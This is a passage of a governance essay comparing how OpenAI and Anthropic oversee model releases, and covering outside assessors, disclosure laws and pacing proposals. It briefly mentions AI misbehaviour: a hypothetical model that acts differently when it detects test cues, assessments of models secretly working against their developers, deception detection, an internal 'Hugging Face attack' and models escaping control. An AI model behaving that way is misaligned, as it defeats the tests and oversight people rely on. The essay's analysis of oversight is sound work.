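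The board was also poorly informed. Toner said in 2024 that the directors learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal. The crisis therefore did not directly test whether a board could stop an unsafe model. Employees would probably accept a delay to one product more readily than the sudden loss of a popular chief executive, especially if the board explained its reasons, which it largely failed to do in 2023.

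### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed giving up the nonprofit's control of the business in exchange for shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say because state law protects charitable assets. After discussions with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it completed a different restructuring that October. The restructuring removed the caps on investors' profits and gave investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the company and will receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

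In return for not opposing the deal, the attorneys general obtained several conditions:

- The foundation appoints every director of the company and can remove them.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.
- The chair of the SSC may not be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and receives the information that its directors receive.
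- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the chair of the SSC, must not be directors of the company.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

These conditions correct some of the weaknesses in OpenAI's governance in 2023. The power to halt a release is far easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive, and the chair of the SSC no longer depends entirely on what Altman decides to tell the foundation.

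The overlap between the two boards is the main weakness. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thought the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals. But since many directors serve on both boards, she said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Altman was on both when the restructuring took effect. The Danish evidence on foundation-owned companies also favors separate boards.

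Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the SSC and sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. In September 2026, a month before the one-year deadline, Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board. He attends meetings of the company's board but cannot vote there. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, later led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He can judge technical evidence for himself, but he has only one vote among many on the foundation's board.

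### How the SSC has used its power

OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee the authority to delay releases in September 2024, a year before the attorneys general made that authority a condition of the restructuring. The chief executive or someone he designates still ordinarily decides whether to release a model, but the committee can intervene.

In late 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the SSC had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He has since testified that it twice formally requested delays. His testimony is the best public evidence that the SSC does more than approve management's plans. A request is weaker than an order, but managers have good reason to agree to one from a committee that can order a halt. The SSC could have made only two requests because most releases were ready or because it was reluctant to object, and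 outsiders cannot tell which from the number alone.

The SSC also depends on the company for much of its information. When OpenAI made it an independent committee in 2024, it planned for company leaders to brief the SSC on the safety tests of major models. Honest briefings can still omit something important because the people giving them may not know it. Before the Hugging Face attack, for example, the leaders of OpenAI's own response did not know what another OpenAI team had seen. The SSC would be better informed if it had technical staff who could read test records themselves and whom the company could not dismiss.

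OpenAI could also try to change the terms. A critic of its structure told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. The attorneys general could refuse, but they are elected politicians, and their successors may have different priorities.

Musk, who had given OpenAI's nonprofit tens of millions of dollars, tried to enforce its original purpose by suing OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, alleging that they had betrayed the purpose of his gifts. In May 2026, a federal jury in California found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. *Musk v. Altman* therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise, and it left the attorneys general as the main enforcers of the foundation's duties.

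### Anthropic's trust and its shares

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent. It set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of stock (Class T) that elects some of the company's directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the number of directors the trust could elect was to increase gradually. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the five trustees are insulated from any financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

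Four of the LTBT's five seats were filled in late October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, runs a global health organization, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, joined in June, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. They have experience of large institutions and national security, but none has made a career in AI safety research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) judged that the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

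The trustees advise Anthropic on critical decisions but do not approve models. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the company's prospectus explicitly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a release, they would normally have to persuade the directors or replace them.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, in what was then the largest flotation ever. The offering raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after costs from the offering and a simultaneous private sale, Zinner (2026) reported in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offering price, Stan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

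Public investors gained little control, because Anthropic divided its stock into five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
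| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Election and removal of the Class T directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders vote their single share together. According to Lichtenberg, if most of them cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of the Class A holders. Selling more stock does not reduce the founders' 50.1%, and they would keep it even after giving away most of their own shares.

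This protects Anthropic from investors who want it to move faster, but the founders still have a large financial stake. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. Having more than that may make little difference to how they live. Pride in the company and a wish to win could matter more to them, and rules about share ownership do not remove those motives.

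### The seventh director

Anthropic's prospectus says that Class T directors will be a majority of the board. As Ortutay explains, the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself, and the other stockholders, in practice the founders, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, who may have the deciding vote, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Newspapers have often reported that the trust can choose four directors, which overstates the trustees' control.

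Stock exchange rules normally require a company's nominating committee to be independent of management. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company", according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on the committee. The trust was meant to check the founders, but its power over the board gave them a legal basis for more influence over the trust's own nominee.

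There is a case for shared approval because a director whom both sides accept is less likely to take orders from either, and a board divided into two hostile groups would govern badly. But it also lets the founders delay an appointment. In early October 2026, before the flotation, one of the trust's seats was empty and the board had six members, three of them chosen by the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the chief executive broke ties under the charter at that time. The trust could have filled the seat itself then, but it left the seat empty for months and so lacked the majority it had on paper. Under the new rules, it needs the committee's approval to fill the seventh seat.

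### Who can overrule the trust

Accounts differ on how secure the trust's powers are. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate it. After reading the October prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule it.

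Some of the disagreement comes from timing, because Fortune's account describes the structure before the flotation and Mowshowitz's describes the one after it. Before the flotation, changing the parts of the charter that concerned the trust required a large stockholder vote, according to the forum post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. A later version that loops examined in October 2026 contained no way for stockholders to override the trust without its consent. Loops presumed that any such power was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The flotation then introduced the founders' share and the employees' Class E stock, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

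If Mowshowitz is right, the people the trust is supposed to check can overrule it if their employees agree. That condition is a real protection, since many employees joined Anthropic because of its mission. But they also own shares, and at OpenAI in 2023 nearly the whole staff sided with the chief executive against the board. Anthropic's employees could achieve the same result by voting, without having to threaten to resign as OpenAI's did.

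Some way to overrule the trust is still reasonable, because the trustees choose their own successors and nobody could otherwise correct a trust that had become careless or eccentric. An override would create less of a conflict of interest if it required approval from someone outside the company, such as a court or a state official.

Anthropic's trust should become stronger as the founders leave, with the trustees holding the most power in the distant future, when the founders have gone. The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups that serve three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. But if very powerful AI arrives within a few years, as the company's leaders expect, the founders will still hold that share when the most important decisions are made.

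### A three-month hold while a rival launches

Suppose a developer has finished a new model that passes all its formal tests. The safety staff have seen signs that it behaves differently when it detects cues that suggest a test, and they want three more months to investigate. A rival has just launched a similar model, and the chief executive wants to release the new model now. The table compares how OpenAI and Anthropic could handle the disagreement. It assumes, for illustration, that the delay would reduce the developer's value by 2%.

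| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who could order a hold against the chief executive's wishes? | The company's board or the SSC | The board |
| Who would lose money? | The foundation, about $2.6 billion | Each founder, about $400 million, but the trustees nothing |
| How would the overseers learn of the concern? | Mainly through company briefings, and through what Kolter receives as an observer | Mainly through directors and managers |
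| Who would examine the evidence for them? | SSC members and company staff | The board's safety and risk committee and company staff |
| Who could reverse the hold? | The foundation's board could change the SSC's membership | Any four of the seven directors |

At OpenAI, the SSC could order the hold even though the model had met every threshold. Directors could not object that the delay would cost money, because the restructuring terms forbid them to consider stockholders' interests on safety questions. The terms would still let them argue that falling behind a less careful rival would harm the mission, and people who believe their company is good for humanity find that argument easy to accept. Replacing SSC members during the dispute would alarm the attorneys general, so the order would probably stand for three months. The greater danger is that the SSC never hears how worried the staff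 are, especially after the dismissals of October 2026.

At Anthropic, the safety staff would need four of the board's seven votes. The trust chose three of the directors by itself, and even if all three agreed with the staff, the staff would still need the vote of the seventh director or of one the founders elected. The trust could replace its own three directors, but that would not give it a fourth vote. The board's safety and risk committee began with two members, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, though Narasimhan knows how a company decides whether a risky product is ready.

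Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the trustees' power over a release would depend on the reason executives gave for it. Executives who argued mainly that a rival had already released something just as dangerous would need the trustees' agreement as well as the board's. They could avoid needing the trustees' agreement by arguing that their model is safe enough whatever the rival does.

The financial stakes affect how much evidence each body is likely to demand. Suppose an accident would destroy half of the developer's value. For someone who cares only about that value, a delay costing 2% is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of an accident by more than 4 percentage points:

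0.02/0.50 = 0.04

If the accident would also do nine times as much damage to everyone else, someone who counts all the damage should accept the same delay for a reduction of more than 0.4 points in its probability. If the safety staff believe three months of work would reduce the chance of an accident by 1 point, an owner thinking of the share price would release the model, while a trustee thinking of the public would wait. This calculation leaves out what customers lose by waiting, which would raise the 0.4-point threshold somewhat.

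On paper, OpenAI's SSC is therefore better able to stop this release, while Anthropic's trustees have less financial reason to allow it. A stronger structure would combine both advantages in a body whose members have no stake in the company, have their own technical staff, and can order a hold directly.

Either company could probably tolerate one three-month delay. Repeated delays would be harder to sustain, because with each one the developer would lose customers and ambitious staff would have a reason to move to the rival. In time, the chief executive could press for new directors who worried less instead of overruling anyone. At both companies, some of the people who approve new directors also run the business.

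## Outside checks and agreements between developers

Outside assessors do not report to a developer's executives, but they may still depend on the developer if it hires them, pays them or decides what they can see. Researchers have measured the effects of similar conflicts of interest in other fields.

### Factory auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting factories to have an auditor measure their emissions three times a year. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system.

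Gujarat already had rules against cheating. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its license for filing false reports. But factories paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently making up some of their readings.

The trial covered 473 factories. Duflo and colleagues left 240 of them under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

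- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid each auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory was within a pollution limit. The new system cut that to about 5%. Under the old system, the auditors' and engineers' findings differed most for particulates such as soot, with auditors finding 7% of factories over the limit and the engineers finding 59%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Factories in the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations,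 or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only as a package and thought each needed the others. For example, surprise checks would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win customers. The system also had the support of a strong regulator. In the year before the trial, Gujarat had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the factories. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator approved the changes and had staff on the study team. Factories could not refuse their assigned auditors.

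AI assessors have a harder job than engineers who measure smoke from a chimney, because nobody can directly measure the chance that a model will escape control. A second team could still repeat an assessor's tests on the same model, which would discourage careless or flattering work.

### Disclosure and sponsorship

An easier remedy is to disclose a conflict of interest without removing it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this by asking volunteers to guess the value of the coins in a jar, with advice from someone who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the volunteers didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if they did.

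Volunteers who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had inflated it, and they earned less than volunteers who did not know about it. The advisers may have exaggerated because they felt free to after giving a warning, or because they wanted to offset the discount they expected. They were strangers playing a short game, whereas professional assessors have reputations to protect. Still, a reader who learns that an assessor depends on a developer for access cannot know how much to discount its report.

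Drug companies' studies show another way bias can affect an assessment. Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers on industry sponsorship for Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical evidence. Studies of drugs and medical devices were 27% more likely to report favorable results if the manufacturer had sponsored them, and 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions. Sponsored studies were no worse than others by the usual measures of quality. Companies may sponsor studies of products they expect to work, but they can also compare a product with a weak alternative or leave disappointing results unpublished. Similarly, an honest and careful AI assessor may write a reassuring report if the developer chooses which models the assessor examines.

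### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Until recently, outside testers often saw a model only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests that late could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wanted developers to accept outside evaluators as "embedded assessors" who work inside the company with access to its staff and systems.

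On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
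| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behavior | Six weeks, with no fee |

The access is narrower than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that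 it expects to deepen the relationships. By early December, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. He also noted that the company presented the program as fulfilling a White House agreement, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

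Payment is less of a problem in Transluce's assessment of OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, and its staff will take no money from OpenAI, which will provide only computing power, equipment and workspace. But OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether they can see more than the agreement allows. Transluce also hopes to begin a larger assessment in early 2027, on terms the two have not yet settled, so it may be asking OpenAI for better access while writing its report on the company. That would give it a reason to be lenient, as Gujarat's auditors had when they wanted a factory to hire them again.

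Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because OpenAI did not plan to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full version, though Not For Private Gain has warned that OpenAI's nonprofit may lack the staff and access it needs for oversight.

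Apollo's terms do not let OpenAI remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Both assessors can publicly explain how the restrictions affected their conclusions. This is useful, but the coin experiment suggests that readers may not allow enough for what is missing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is standard in computer security, where early publication can help attackers.

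OpenAI's rules for assessors also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period usually makes people wait before moving between an assessor and the company it assesses. It does more than disclosure because it weakens the incentive to please a future employer. But it cannot stop a developer from buying the assessor. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

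### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive broader, employee-like access. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, the team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

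METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government and a bank can't send them away.

METR's first reports under this kind of access came out on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents that autumn, so it is evidently willing to publish findings that a developer would rather not hear.

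Readers cannot easily check those findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic had a commercial reason to keep this evidence secret, but it may also have been right to do so, since knowing a rival's capabilities can make a race more dangerous. One solution is to publish evidence about precautions and let a second independent group see the evidence about capabilities.

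### Disclosure laws and outside audits

Either company could decline to renew these arrangements. Laws are harder to avoid, but American law has so far focused more on making developers disclose information than on having anyone check it.

Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and say what part outside evaluators played in assessing each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act is similar, but allows 72 hours for reporting incidents and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Neither law requires an outside audit. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice agree to outside evaluation of their most dangerous models, unless a model is similar to one already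 shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

Penalties are another weakness. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Suppose hiding an incident saves a developer $50 million and the state has a 20% chance of finding out. The fine would have to exceed

$50 million/0.20 = $250 million

before a developer that cared only about money would report the incident. Bad publicity and other lawsuits add to the real cost of being caught, but the fine alone is far too small.

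The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September 2026, includes a promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to hire auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the first auditors may have to start without them.

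In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress make outside checks compulsory. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommends annual audits of large developers and tests of the most capable models by CAISI, the federal testing center. The table compares these proposals with the Gujarat trial.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays the assessor | Who can act on a bad result |
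|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old system | The factory | The factory | The state regulator |
| Gujarat's trial | Random assignment | A central fund | The state regulator |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Nobody | OpenAI and its foundation |
| OpenAI's proposed annual audits | The developer | Presumably the developer | Whoever enforces the law |
| OpenAI's proposed CAISI tests | Congress | The government | The developer |

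The proposed audits repeat the main weakness of Gujarat's old system, in which companies chose and paid their own auditors. OpenAI suggests that CAISI certify some outside assessors, but Gujarat also certified its auditors. Congress could instead charge developers a fee and have CAISI assign auditors and pay them from the fee. There are too few qualified groups for CAISI to choose purely at random, but a developer could at least no longer replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

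### Government testing institutes

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute test new models by agreement with developers. Governments pay for the tests, so the institutes don't need to win customers, but they can still belong to a government that wants the industry to grow. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which promotes American business, and CAISI's tasks include protecting American AI companies from burdensome foreign rules. Japan's nuclear regulator was similarly placed inside the economy ministry before the Fukushima accident.

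Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI could recommend safeguards but not "approve or block deployments", and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress could therefore weaken the tests just by underfunding CAISI.

Deadlines can also make reviews worse. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that medicines the US Food and Drug Administration approved just before its deadlines later had more safety problems than other medicines, though the agency disputed their analysis.

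### Employees who report dangers

Employees may notice things that a visiting assessor would not know to ask about. Under OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, staff can report any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm society. The company counts trying to fire someone for such a report as retaliation, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has retaliated.

SB 53 legally protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not protect reports to outside evaluators. This omission matters because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, one of whom described a dispute over communication with METR. Apollo's terms leave a similar gap, since an engineer OpenAI has not approved can't warn Apollo in confidence. Lawmakers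 could close both gaps by making embedded assessors lawful recipients of staff reports.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

A developer under better outside checks still faces pressure to keep up with its rivals. To address that pressure, OpenAI promises in its Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" rival is about to reach AGI first, OpenAI will drop out of the race and help that rival instead. The Charter leaves the details to later agreements, but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as what a typical trigger might be.

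In Armstrong and colleagues' model, fewer teams usually mean less danger. A team that dropped out and shared its people and computing power with a careful rival might reduce the danger further, because the rival would have less need to cut corners.

The promise in OpenAI's Charter is hard to apply. OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is careful enough, and few companies think their main competitor is more responsible than they are. Several developers could have a better than even chance of success within two years, and the Charter has no rule for deciding which of them should stop. An outside judge would help. METR is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle compare them if both companies let it use what it learned for that purpose.

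An agreement between leading competitors to stop competing might also break antitrust law. OpenAI has asked for legal certainty for developers that cooperate on safety, but its examples all involve sharing information, such as lessons from accidents. Withdrawing from the race would need much broader permission, and probably the consent of investors who funded OpenAI so that it would win.

### Pacing the frontier

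In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a proposal for a coordinated slowdown. The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to control the speed of automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

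The signatories said they needed help because every company is under pressure not to slow down alone, the same reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause. A joint statement can reduce that pressure a little by showing each company that people at its rivals feel the same way. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, signed partly for this reason, and wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. But the signatories gave up little by signing, and their employers did not slow down.

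In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow the rate at which they improved their models. Leicht (2026) objected in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody had worked out what pacing would involve, so supporters could promise benefits that no actual mechanism would deliver.

The same day, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that developers regularly disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then shift computing power away from research on capabilities. In one example, a developer cuts that research from 64% of its computing power to 19% and raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%, so it could earn more money while making slower progress. Larsen and Dean estimated that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion",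 in which AI rapidly builds better AI, by about a year. They thought this was probably too little to prevent disaster, and wanted governments to use the time to agree on something stronger.

A percentage cap on capability research depends on an auditor who can tell that research from other work. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may improve both its safety and its abilities, so a developer would have a reason to call it safety research. The cap also preserves the lead of the largest companies. A developer with ten times as much computing power as a rival can still do ten times as much capability research when both obey the cap. Smaller companies could reasonably suspect the leaders of supporting the cap to protect their position.

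Countries outside the agreement are another difficulty. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argued in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, which copy American models' abilities and could steal their methods. But Lifland later wrote that reducing the danger to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. Amodei appears to expect more from slowing down within the United States. Even if he is right, a developer would need proof that its American rivals had slowed down too, and assessors cannot reliably provide that proof if a company can restrict them or send them away.

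### Giving release decisions to an outside body

Full functional separation would give an outside body the power to approve or refuse a new model. No American agency has this power. A 2026 White House order gave the government early access to frontier models for up to 30 days, but the White House said the order did not create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to Allow US Government Early Access to Frontier Models*. The European Commission can act to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, but does not approve models in advance.

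The strongest reason for separation is that the reviewer makes different mistakes from the developer. Suppose a developer notices 70% of dangerous models before release, and an outside reviewer would also notice 70%. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch

1 − (0.30 × 0.30) = 91%

If the reviewer reads only the developer's own test results, it will miss mostly the same models as the developer, and the figure will stay close to 70%. So a body with legal power but no access or technical staff would add little. Embedded assessors are useful even if they cannot stop a release, because they could gather evidence for a body that can.

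The main drawback of separation is that expertise would be hard to get. The people who understand frontier models best mostly work for developers, at salaries that a government would find hard to match. But safety researchers could still study models where they are built while other people decide whether a model is safe enough to release. This would keep most of the advantage that Anthropic claims for doing safety research at the frontier, though the people deciding would still need some experts of their own. Temporary government posts for AI researchers, which OpenAI has proposed, could supply some, ideally with a cooling-off period before they returned to a developer.

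Review also takes time, and the public loses out when it delays a useful model. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request* reports that OpenAI complied when the government asked it to restrict its GPT-5.6 models, but argued that such restrictions kept its best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. Starting the review before the model is ready shortens the delay. If assessors inside the company can finish 45 days of a 60-day review by then, the release is only 15 days late.

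To prevent accidents like the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test inside OpenAI, an outside body would need power over some training and internal use as well as releases. Requiring approval for every experiment would slow all research, including safety research. It would be more practical to set conditions for dangerous kinds of tests, such as proof that the model cannot reach the internet, and let inspectors stop any test that broke them.

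A government could also abuse an approval body for political ends. If the Trump administration had controlled model approvals when it tried to punish Anthropic over its limits on military use, it could have threatened to hold up the company's next release. Published criteria, fixed terms for the body's leaders and quick appeals to a court would make such abuse harder. Without these protections, even a body with no commercial stake in the developer could refuse a safe model, or approve a dangerous one, because a president wanted it to.
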